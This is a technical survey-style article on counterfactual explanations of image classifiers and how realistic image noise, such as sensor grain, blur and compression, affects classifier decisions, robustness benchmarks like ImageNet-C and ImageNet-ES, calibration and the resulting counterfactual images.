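# Counterfactual Explanations of Image Classifiers under Realistic Noise

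## Counterfactual images and what makes one a good explanation

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a copy of an image, altered so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. Comparing the copy with the original shows what change was enough to alter the decision, which gives some evidence of what the decision depended on. Researchers have made such images for classifiers of faces, handwritten digits and tissue samples, often to find out whether a classifier uses the wrong part of the image even when its answer is correct.

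Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of road signs. An engineer gives it two photographs of the same 30 speed limit sign, one sharp and one grainy and taken at dusk, and wants to know what would have to look different in each for the classifier to output "80". For the sharp photograph, the result is an altered copy in which the 3 has closed into an 8, which is about what one would hope for. For the grainy one, two things can go wrong. The classifier may misclassify the original sign as a 50, in which case the engineer gets an explanation of a different decision. Or it may still output "30", but the grain changes the explanation, so the altered copy has a darker rim and a few missing specks instead of a closed digit.

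A classifier is a function f that turns an image x into one score per class, usually numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and its decision is the class with the highest score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. The decision boundary between "30" and "80" is the set of points where those two scores tie for first place. A counterfactual image x′ lies on the other side of that boundary, in the target class that the engineer chose, and the edit is the difference x′ − x. Definitions vary slightly in what they require. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) requires an edit that is meaningful and perceptible yet minimal. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), any image that changes the classification counts in principle, and the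 closer it is to the original, the better.

### The search for a counterfactual image

The standard recipe comes from a paper about loans and data protection law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to give people reasons of the form "with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have got the loan". Ideally the reason describes the closest possible world in which the decision comes out differently. To find it, they hold the classifier fixed and look for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

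λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the classification loss. It is zero when f(x′), the target class's score on the altered image, equals y′, the score it should reach. The second term penalizes changes by measuring the distance from the original image. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Wachter and colleagues raise it step by step, solving for x′ each time, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

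A made-up example shows why λ has to rise. Suppose the sharp photograph has an "80" score of 0.02 and the wanted score is 1. Leaving the photograph alone gives a loss of 0.96λ. Closing the 3 raises the score to 0.98 but adds 5 in distance. At λ = 1, the unchanged photograph has the lower loss (0.96 against 5), while at λ = 10 the edited one does (5.004 against 9.6).

Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by adding up the absolute change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies across the data (its median absolute deviation). Sums of absolute changes tend to favour solutions that leave most features unchanged, and a short list of changes is easier to explain to a person. Their experiments used tables of data on law students' grades and on diabetes. Even there, the search with a plain squared distance gave students values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for a race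 variable that could only be 0 or 1. Forcing the variable to 0 or 1 fixed this, but there is no comparably simple rule for making 150,528 pixel values look like a road sign.

Later work on images keeps the two terms but changes the details. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same sum, with a general loss as the first term. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024), an overview, multiplies the distance by λ instead of the loss, so a large λ has the opposite effect from the one above.

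### Adversarial perturbations, and why generators came in

With λ back at 10, a third candidate makes changes across the whole photograph that are too faint to see. It also raises the "80" score to 0.98, but its distance is only 3. The objective has no term that penalizes invisible changes, so this candidate's total is 3.004, lower and therefore better than the closed digit's 5.004.

Such veils exist for most ordinary image classifiers and are called adversarial perturbations. The fast gradient sign method, which Oueslati and colleagues use as their example, moves every pixel value up or down by the same tiny step, in whichever direction pushes the score the intended way. Where the classifier behaves roughly like a weighted sum, the effects of all 150,528 steps add up. Random grain of the same strength raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels.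 With equal weights, the computed veil moves the score by about the square root of 150,528, or 388, times as much as typical grain does. An adversarial perturbation is therefore very different from realistic noise, even where the two look equally faint, and results about one don't apply to the other without further argument.

Adversarial perturbations and counterfactual images have almost the same formal definition. Wachter and colleagues described the smallest class-changing perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) defines both as the closest input that gets a different target class, and examines why only one of them seems to explain something. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are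 equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are usually distinguished by their purpose, since an attacker wants a change that people miss, while an explainer wants one they can see and name. That seems right but incomplete. The classifier really does respond to an adversarial perturbation, so the perturbation is an accurate account of its behaviour, but a person can't learn anything by looking at it. Wachter and colleagues suggested informally that the perturbed image falls slightly outside the space of real images, and they concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for natural images until someone could characterise that space.

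One solution is to train a classifier that resists adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) objects that such training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, and that an explainer should be able to deal with any classifier it is given. The second objection seems stronger, because an engineer who substitutes a more robust classifier ends up explaining the substitute. Another solution, from Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, is to take a real image from the target class and look for a region that pushes the decision towards that class when pasted over a region of the original. Most recent work instead limits the search to images that a generative model can produce. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe their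 version as an adversarial attack on the generative model's compact representation of the image. Most of this work uses one of three families of generative model.

An autoencoder has one network that compresses an image into a latent code, a short list of numbers, and another that rebuilds the image from the code. Training a variational autoencoder also spreads the codes out so that a new code drawn from the same region should still give a plausible image. The search then runs over codes instead of pixels, with the same two terms as before, and the images it produces tend to be blurry.

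A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to distinguish them from real photographs. For counterfactual images, the first network typically receives the original image, the target class and some random numbers. GANs make sharp images, but their training is unstable and their output can lose variety.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training it is given noisy images, x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, and learns to predict ε. Here x_0 is the clean image, ε is random noise and ᾱ_t is a factor that falls towards 0 as the step t rises. To make a counterfactual image, a method adds noise to the original up to some middle step, which wipes out the detail, and then removes the noise while steering each step towards the target class. This added noise is part of the method and is unrelated to grain in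 the photograph. Oueslati and colleagues describe diffusion models as the current standard for making counterfactual images.

### Criteria of quality

Validity is the share of counterfactual images that the classifier assigns to the target class. It is the easiest criterion to measure but probably the least informative, since a perturbation too faint to see can also make the classifier assign an image to that class.

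Proximity is how close the counterfactual image is to its original, and sparsity is how few things the edit changes. A faint veil over the whole image keeps it close to the original but changes every pixel, so the edit is proximate without being sparse. Sparsity also depends on whether one counts pixels or larger units such as digits. Closing the loops of a 3 to make an 8 changes hundreds of pixels but only one digit.

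Realism is how closely the counterfactual image resembles real ones, and it matters for more than appearance. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* points out that if a method inserts an object and also leaves strange artefacts, nobody can tell which of the two changed the decision.

For a while, research on counterfactual images mostly optimised closeness to the original and image quality. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann et al., 2025) argues that this confuses explaining with image editing, and returns to a list of criteria that Swartout and Moore drew up for expert systems in 1993. The two that matter most here are faithfulness and understandability. Faithfulness, which the paper calls "fidelity", is how far the explanation reflects what the classifier itself responds to. An ugly image that shows the feature the classifier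 uses is therefore more useful than an attractive one that hides it. Understandability is whether the intended reader can make sense of the edit. The paper measures it by sparsity over nameable attributes such as smiling or hair colour. Sparsity is one minus the ratio of the average change in the other attributes to the largest change, so an edit to a single attribute scores 1.

Bender and colleagues also tested whether a generator is enough to keep adversarial perturbations out. They took the counterfactual images that changed the classifier's decision and ran them through a second network, trained to copy the classifier from a different random start. An edit that works only on the first network presumably exploits some accident of its weights. In one test, on photographs of faces where an artificial copyright tag was correlated with smiling, a diffusion method called DiME changed the classifier's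 decision in 88.5% of cases, but only 12.4% of those images also changed the copy's decision. The figures for their own method were 94% and 100%. That method searches for edits using a smoothed copy of the classifier, so testing on another copy favors it, and the gap may overstate its advantage. DiME's low score still suggests that an edit can look realistic and be adversarial. One could also argue that a faithful explanation should include accidents of the weights, since this particular classifier responds to them. Bender and colleagues chose a different meaning of faithfulness, in which the edit should follow the classifier's main tendencies.

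The criteria conflict, as the road sign shows. Suppose the 3 is worn and its gaps have nearly closed, so that the classifier only slightly favors "30" over "80". The nearest counterfactual image darkens a few pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, while the understandable one closes the gaps completely and is several times as far from the original. Bender and colleagues make the same point with a face halfway between smiling and serious, and say that the counterfactual should change the mouth decisively.

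A counterfactual image can also be realistic without being faithful to the classifier. Suppose the 80 signs in the training photographs mostly stood against open sky, and the classifier learned to rely on the sky. A faithful counterfactual image would keep the 30 and put sky behind it. But the training photographs include few such images, so a generator trained on them is likely to add the sky and the 8 together. The result looks realistic, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the classifier reads digits. Classifiers often rely on such shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright tag, wolves by snow, and pneumonia by markers that differed between hospitals. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz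 and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of mixed change for a blond-hair classifier, where some fast methods change hair colour and apparent gender together. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also warns of explanations that don't match the classifier's actual decision logic, and cites work that ranks faithfulness above plausibility.

None of these criteria measures stability, which is whether two copies of one image get similar explanations. The engineer with the grainy photograph needs that comparison, but Kirilenko and colleagues listed stability among the open questions. Their evidence came from tabular data, where slight manipulations of the input could drastically alter the counterfactual. They left open whether generators would be more or less stable.

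### What people draw when asked for a counterfactual

Whether an explanation is understandable depends on the people reading it, but few papers test this with people. A survey that *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) cites found user evaluations of any sort in 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations. There is even less evidence for images. In a bird-identification study by Goyal and colleagues with 26 participants, those who saw counterfactual regions got 77.8% right, compared with 71.1% for those with no explanation and 74.3% for those whose explanation highlighted regions without a contrast. These differences were not statistically significant at the usual levels.

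In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, the later publication of the same 2022 study, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2024) asked people to make the counterfactual images themselves. The usual test has people rate machine-made explanations.

The main experiment used 50 handwritten digits that a classifier with 98.93% accuracy had misclassified. Forty-two computer science students saw each digit with the classifier's answer and the correct one, and added or erased pixels to help the classifier label it correctly. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes needed. A pilot with five more people used 30 misclassified doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. The researchers then ran four methods on the same images: Wachter and colleagues' search method, two methods that add an autoencoder to keep the result realistic, and Revise, which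 searches the latent codes of a variational autoencoder.

People made much larger edits than three of the four methods. On the digits, the fourth method, Revise, made edits that were larger than the human ones by one measure of distance and about equal by another. People made smaller edits when told to change as little as possible, but these were still larger than the machine-made ones. People also added recognisable features, such as rotor blades on a helicopter that the classifier had labelled a mushroom. Their digits looked like ordinary members of the correct class, and the classifier's mean confidence in them was 0.94, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for the three methods that made small edits and 0.33 for Revise. Since Revise also made large edits, size alone doesn't explain the classifier's higher confidence in the human ones.

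For each image, Delaney and colleagues compared the machine's version with the average of all the human versions. Averaging makes the finding about size safer, because an image's distance to the average of several versions is never greater than its average distance to each of them. But it may make the finding about typical digits look stronger than it is, since the mean of forty-two drawings of a 5 probably looks more like a textbook 5 than most of the drawings do.

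More importantly, the students' target class was always the true one, so they were making a bad 5 into a better 5, whereas the engineer wants to turn a good 30 into an 80. This fits the published abstract, which attributes the gap between people and machines to differing "explanation goals". The students also couldn't see how the classifier worked, so they drew what they knew about fives and helicopters, and would never have thought of painting in the sky. The study is decent evidence that a reader will probably understand more from one visible, nameable change than from the smallest change that works, but it can't show that such a change is faithful to the classifier.

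One result is close to the case of the grainy photograph. The people who drew the doodles had 20 seconds for each, and some never finished. The classifier mistook one unfinished pizza for a mushroom. All four methods failed to produce a plausible counterfactual image from it, while the participants drew in what was missing. Delaney and colleagues suspect that incomplete drawings may prevent the generative models from reconstructing the class at all. This evidence is anecdotal, since only five people took part in the pilot, and missing strokes differ from sensor grain.

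## Noise in real images and what it does to classifiers

Realistic noise is degradation that comes from taking, storing or sending an image and doesn't change the image's true class. Examples include blur, poor exposure, compression and the grain in the engineer's dusk photograph. The main experiments on such noise measure how it affects a classifier's decision and confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about counterfactual images.

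### From light to file

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, divide the making of a digital photograph into four steps, and noise can enter at each one. Light reaches the camera, the sensor converts it into an electrical signal, the camera processes the signal, and the result becomes an image file.

Fog, dust or smoke scatters light on its way to the camera, and snow in the air or frost on the lens hides part of the view. If the sign is out of focus, light from each point on it spreads over a small disc instead of landing on one pixel. Motion spreads the light along a line. A car at 50 km/h moves 23 cm during an exposure of 1/60 of a second, and 1.4 cm during one of 1/1000. Either way, each pixel of the blurred photograph is a weighted average of nearby pixels in a sharp one, so fine detail such as the gaps in a 3 disappears before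 coarse detail such as the red rim.

Grain in photographs is largely photon noise, also called shot noise, which arises because photons arrive at random. The number of photons a pixel collects therefore varies between exposures. If the average is λ, the count K follows a Poisson distribution, P(K = k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!. Its variance equals its mean, so its standard deviation is √λ. In daylight, with λ = 10,000, that is 100 photons, or 1% of the signal, while at dusk, with λ = 100, it is 10 photons, or 10%.

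The sensor's electronics add read noise, an error in measuring the charge that the photons released. The usual model is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) error with mean zero and a fixed standard deviation σ, which brings the total variance to λ + σ². With σ = 5, the standard deviation of the dusk pixel rises only from 10 to 11.2, but in a deep shadow with λ = 9 it rises from 3 to 5.8, which is 65% of the signal.

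A photographer can brighten a picture taken at dusk by changing one of three camera settings, but each has a drawback. A higher ISO amplifies noise along with the signal. A slower shutter collects more light but blurs moving objects, while a wider aperture does so but leaves less of the scene in focus. Poorly chosen settings make the picture too dark, or so bright that pixels reach their maximum value and lose all detail. If the camera's estimate of the light's colour is also wrong, the picture takes on a tint.

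The camera's noise reduction smooths away some grain and some real detail. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail of each block only approximately, which can leave visible block edges and ripples around sharp lines. After these steps, the errors at neighbouring pixels are no longer independent, so neither the Poisson nor the Gaussian model exactly describes the noise in the finished file. As Baek and colleagues stress, processing also can't restore what the sensor never recorded.

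Ultrasound images have a grain called speckle, which forms because echoes from structures too small to see add up in some places and cancel in others. A simple model of speckle multiplies each pixel by a random number close to 1. If that number typically varies by 10%, a pixel of brightness 200 changes by about 20 and a pixel of brightness 20 by about 2. Gaussian noise is added to the pixel instead, so it would typically change both by the same amount.

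### Corruption that keeps the class and corruption that changes it

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses an average to measure robustness to realistic noise and a worst case to measure robustness to adversarial perturbations. Corruption robustness is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the corruptions c that occur in practice: E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], where y is the true class. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability of a correct answer under any perturbation δ smaller than a size limit b: min_{‖δ‖<b} P(f(x + δ) = y). Suppose that of 1,000 random patterns of faint grain, 990 leave the classifier's correct answer, "30", unchanged and 10 change it. The average for this photograph is 99%, while the worst case is 0.

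Wrong labels are a separate problem, although people also call them noise. If someone labelled a few 80 signs as 30 in the training data, the classifier learns a slightly wrong boundary even though the photographs are fine. A change in subject is different from both. A foreign sign in an unfamiliar typeface may confuse the classifier as badly as grain does, but nothing has degraded the image.

The size of a change to an image is a poor guide to whether it preserves the image's true class. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) call a perturbation safe if it preserves the true class and unsafe if it doesn't. They alter a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, and the largest change to any pixel value is the same each time (240 on a scale of 255). Gaussian noise, motion blur and a shift in saturation leave a picture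 of a rose hip, but the fourth alteration produces a picture of something else.

Their alternative measures how far a perturbation moves the image towards another class. Let u be a direction that leads from the image x to another class, and let g(x, u) be the distance at which the true class changes. The threat of a perturbation δ is the largest value, over all such directions, of

max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

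where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of δ along u. If the class changes 50 units away and the noise moves the image 5 units in that direction, the ratio is 0.1, however large the noise is in other directions. Random grain mostly cancels out along any one direction, just as it does in a classifier's score, which is why heavy grain can be safe. In practice Muthukumar and colleagues have to estimate the directions from training images of other classes.

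Blur is a harder case for this definition. Suppose the engineer's camera is so out of focus that a 3 and an 8 look identical. The sign on the road still reads 30, so in one sense the true class is unchanged. But an 80 sign could have produced the same pixels, and a rule that gives every image exactly one true class, as Muthukumar and colleagues assume, must be wrong about one of the two signs. It seems better to count blur as realistic noise only while the classes can still be told apart from the image. Past that point the right answer is "30 or 80", and a classifier that outputs "30" can be right only by chance.

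People and classifiers don't fail on the same images, so testing whether people can still read a sign doesn't show whether a classifier can. Baek and colleagues photographed the same pictures under many camera settings. Some of the settings that gave the highest classifier accuracy produced images so bright that people had trouble making out the object, while some with the lowest accuracy produced images that were easier for people to interpret.

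Suppose one hospital's scanner leaves a faint stripe on every image, and that hospital treats the sickest patients. The stripe then predicts the diagnosis, so a classifier can use it as a shortcut, like the hospital markers in the pneumonia example. Despite this correlation, the stripe counts as realistic noise, because the definition depends on what adding it would do, and adding it to a healthy patient's scan wouldn't make the patient ill.

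It is less clear whether motion blur from a tremor counts as noise. If an illness makes patients tremble in the scanner, the blur reflects a symptom, and a doctor could reasonably treat it as evidence of the illness. Blur added by computer to a healthy patient's scan is noise, because the patient is still healthy. However, sharpening an ill patient's scan would remove true information about the patient.

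### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich gave the field its standard test in 2019. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 simulated corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise (stray coloured pixels, which bit errors can cause)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
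- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, so every image has 75 altered versions. Researchers are asked not to train on these corruptions, but they can use four extra ones for tuning, including a form of speckle noise.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each classifier with AlexNet, an older network. If E_s is the classifier's error rate at severity s of a corruption and A_s is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

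CE = (E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4 + E_5) / (A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4 + A_5)

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Suppose a classifier's error rates under motion blur are 40, 50, 60, 75 and 85%, and AlexNet's are 65, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The sums are 310 and 400, so the corruption error is 77.5%. This means that the classifier makes about three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet, and its own average error is 62%.

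ResNet-50, which researchers still use as a baseline, had corruption errors ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass. The 15 rounded values average 76.9, and Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7, presumably from unrounded figures. This is lower than AlexNet's 100, but ResNet-50 also makes fewer mistakes on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). The relative mCE separates the two effects by subtracting each network's clean error before dividing. In the motion blur example, with clean errors of 24% and 43.5%, the sums become 190 and 182.5 and the ratio rises to 104%. ResNet-50's actual relative mCE was 105%, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

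Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error alongside the mCE and notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the test. The official images, for instance, are lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the "Gaussian noise" images have some compression artifacts.

Classifiers can improve on the benchmark without becoming robust to noise in general. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows how this can happen even when nobody trains on the test corruptions. One network trained on images that overlaid several shifted copies of a picture did much better on motion blur, which such overlays happen to resemble.

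They therefore built ImageNet-C-bar from corruptions unlike the original 15. They made 30 candidates, described each by the average shift it caused in a network's last hidden layer, and picked the 10 furthest from ImageNet-C by this measure. These include checkerboards, sparkles and concentric sine waves. At the severities used, the new test was about as hard as the old one for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 (57.7% error against 58.1%). All seven special training methods they tried did worse on the new test than on the old, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. The best of them altered training images in many ways. Compared with ordinary training, it cut the error on one kind of striped noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on dark sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

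Mintun and colleagues compare testing on 15 corruptions to testing an ordinary machine learning model on only 15 examples. Their own set of corruptions is a check on generality rather than a step towards realism. They adapted it from image filters and noise distributions available online, although Muthukumar and colleagues describe its corruptions as coming from a larger real-world set. It includes checkerboard patterns, which few cameras produce.

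### Simulated corruption and real cameras

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time to finished photographs, most of them well exposed. At dusk, a camera captures an image that is dim, grainy and blurred by motion all at once, then applies its own noise reduction and compression. Darkening a well-exposed photograph also keeps most of the detail that a sensor would fail to record in low light.

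To test real captures, Baek and colleagues displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room. They photographed each one with two ceiling lamps on and off, using automatic exposure and dozens of manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images in 200 classes.

They then trained versions of ResNet-50 on differently altered images. Adding aggressive digital alterations to mild ones raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on the camera images fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. That drop could be chance, but the gain clearly did not carry over to the camera images. Replacing half of the training images with real captures, and using no digital alterations of colour or texture, gave 55.8% on the camera images. A ready-made ResNet-50 with the same aggressive training scored 61.4% on them, against 50.2% for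 the plain version, but it had also been trained on a larger collection of photographs, so the source of the improvement is unclear. Mintun and colleagues suggest that results on simulated corruption predict results on real corruption when the network represents the two similarly. That would explain why earlier studies of the question disagreed.

The camera's settings mattered more than most differences between networks. The table shows accuracy on the original pictures and on three sets of captures.

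| Network | Originals | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With the lamps on, ResNet-50 got 79.0% right under its five best settings and 4.5% under its five worst. Part of this drop comes from images that had lost the features that identify the object. Nobody should expect a classifier to get these right, and they don't meet the definition of realistic noise. DINOv2-g, which has 1.1 billion parameters, about 40 times as many as ResNet-50, coped much better. The two smaller networks did worse with automatic exposure, which camera makers design for human eyes, than with the average manual setting.

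Screens are also poor substitutes for objects such as road signs, because they emit their own light and room lighting may have little effect on them. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore made ImageNet-ES Diverse, a follow-up dataset of 192,000 images of objects that don't emit light, described in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the cameras photographed printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Both datasets consist of photographs of photographs, without depth or movement, so they cover exposure and sensor noise much better than motion blur or weather.

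### Results from 2025 by severity and type

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 classifiers on ImageNet-C and on several other kinds of altered image. They call every alteration an "attack", even blur and snow, which aren't computed against a classifier. They measure the share of correctly classified images that a classifier misclassifies after corruption. This share is lower than the error rate because it leaves out images the classifier already got wrong. The table gives it in percent at each severity, over all 19 corruptions (the original 15 and the four extra).

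| Classifier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L-14 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 29.6 |
| BEiTv2, larger ImageNet | 6.6 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 20.7 | 31.1 |
| BEiTv2, standard ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.1 | 17.4 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| DFN-2B | 6.7 | 13.5 | 19.3 | 28.7 | 41.6 |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion images | 8.5 | 16.1 | 22.0 | 32.4 | 45.5 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million images | 10.4 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 37.9 | 51.6 |

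The classifiers perform similarly at severity 1 but differ by 22 points at severity 5, so a test with only mild noise would miss most of the differences between them. Even the best classifier loses almost a third of its correct answers at severity 5. If it classified 80% of clean images correctly, it would still classify about 56% correctly at that severity.

The MetaCLIP network trained on more data did better than the other, but a BEiTv2 trained on only 1.2 million images did better than both. That comparison isn't quite fair, since BEiTv2 trained on ImageNet's own labels, while the other networks learned from captioned web images and had to match each photograph to a class name. Across all 36 classifiers, Zimmerli and colleagues estimate that making a network ten times larger reduces the share of correct answers it loses by 12.5 points, while using ten times more training data reduces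 it by only about half a point. These estimates pool ImageNet-C with geometric masks, pasted backgrounds and artistic renderings, so they may not hold for noise alone.

The same study changed brightness and colour separately, which is similar to errors in exposure or white balance. The four classifiers in the table that learned from web captions lost between 8.7% and 15.0% of their correct answers when brightness was changed randomly, but only 2.2% to 4.1% when saturation was changed.

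For a fuller breakdown by type there are results on much smaller images. Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025), in *MoireDB*, trained one kind of network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. They trained it five times, each time mixing the training pictures with different patterns, such as fractals or interference fringes. The table shows the lowest and highest error among the five versions for some of the 15 corruptions. (The paper's tables label these numbers as accuracy, but their averages match the error rates it reports elsewhere.)

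| Corruption | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 31.2% | 52.0% |
| Shot noise | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Frosted glass blur | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| Defocus blur | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| Motion blur | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| Fog | 22.1% | 28.2% |
| Brightness | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| JPEG compression | 34.4% | 46.0% |

The choice of patterns changed the error under Gaussian noise by about 21 points and under defocus by about one. Whether a classifier "tolerates grain but not blur" therefore depends heavily on its training. Grain and compression were among the harder corruptions in all five versions, and brightness was always the easiest. The networks were small and the pictures tiny, so the order may differ for large photographs.

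### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence is the highest of its class scores, such as 0.9 for "30". Confidence falls to some extent when noise makes the answer unreliable. In their 2025 paper, Baek and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers from three networks on ImageNet-ES and found that answers with higher confidence were more likely to be right. Four methods designed to detect unusual images separated correct from incorrect answers less well. Those methods are meant mainly to detect unfamiliar objects, and a dark photograph of a dog still shows a familiar one. The 2024 study similarly found that the closer the camera settings brought accuracy to zero, the more images ViM, a recent detection method, accepted as normal.

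Such results show that confidence can rank images from more to less reliably classified. Calibration is a stricter requirement because confidence must match accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given with confidence 0.7 are correct. Suppose a classifier labels 100 sharp signs with confidence 0.9 and gets 90 right, then labels 100 grainy signs with confidence 0.7 and gets 50 right. Its confidence ranks the two groups correctly and matches its accuracy on the sharp signs, but is 20 percentage points too high on the grainy ones.

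In the camera experiments, ResNet-50 was right on 32.2% of the images taken with automatic exposure, so a calibrated version would need an average confidence of about 0.32 on them. Training on clean photographs does nothing in particular to make a network lower its scores by that much. Networks also differ in calibration to begin with, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich measured stability only by changes in the predicted classes, not by class scores. To find out how often predictions with a score of 0.7 are right at dusk, an engineer has to check them on labelled dusk photographs, because results from sharp photographs may not apply.

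## How noise reaches the counterfactual image

Noise in a photograph can alter its counterfactual image by changing how the classifier responds to the photograph or how the generator processes it. In *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025) added faint Gaussian noise to handwritten digits and measured how much the output of three generators changed. Such measurements don't show at which step the change arose, so the path of noise through a generator is mostly inferred from the generator's design, and experiments have checked only a few of the steps.

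### The classifier's response

If grain makes the classifier output "50" for the dusk photograph of the 30 sign, the counterfactual image shows what separates an 80 from a supposed 50. With only two classes, noise can even reverse the edit. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) always choose the opposite of the predicted class as the target. If noise makes their classifier label a smiling face "not smiling", the method will try to add a smile instead of removing one. Experiments have repeatedly shown that realistic noise changes predicted classes. The explanation then answers a different question, which hardly needs testing because it follows from the definition of a counterfactual image.

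Noise can also change the target class without changing the predicted class, because some methods choose the target themselves. Suppose the sharp photograph scores 0.90 for "30", 0.06 for "80" and 0.04 for "50", while the grainy one scores 0.70, 0.13 and 0.17. The classifier predicts "30" for both, but a method that targets the runner-up turns the first into an 80 and the second into a 50. *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (Khorram and Li, 2022) describes the Contrastive Explanation Method as choosing its target this way.

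Even if the predicted class and the target class stay the same, noise can still change the distance and direction to the boundary. If the classifier is a weighted sum, the lead of "30" over "80" is m(x) = w · x + b, and the distance to the boundary is m(x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w. Noise δ changes the lead by w · δ. With m = 4 and ‖w‖ = 2, the boundary is 2 units away, and grain that lowers the lead by 1 reduces this distance to 1.5 units. The shortest edit becomes a quarter smaller but keeps its direction.

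Real networks are curved, so the gradient changes too, by approximately Hδ for small noise, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Several different edits may also cross the boundary. If closing the 3 takes an edit of length 5.0 and darkening the rim takes one of 5.1, noise that changes these lengths by only 0.2 can make darkening the rim the shorter edit. A small change in the photograph then produces a completely different edit. This is still an inference from geometry for photographs with realistic noise, but experiments support it for the much heavier noise inside diffusion models.

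The counterfactual image can change even when the edit doesn't. If the same edit e suits both photographs, x and x + δ, the counterfactual images are x + e and x + δ + e. They differ by the grain, δ, even though the explanation is the same.

### Search over a latent code: REVISE

*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) presents REVISE, a method meant to tell rejected borrowers what they could realistically change. It was designed for tables such as credit records, but other researchers have applied it to images.

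REVISE first encodes the image x as a latent code z₀, usually with the encoder of a variational autoencoder. Starting from z₀, it changes the code z in small steps that reduce the usual sum of classification loss and weighted distance, computed on the decoded image G(z). It stops when the classifier assigns G(z) to the target class.

Noise first affects the code z₀. Grain that was absent from the encoder's training data may shift the code in a direction that represents something else, such as thicker strokes. Bad encoding could also explain why generative models failed to turn a few strokes of an unfinished doodle into a pizza, but those failures don't establish that grain is badly encoded.

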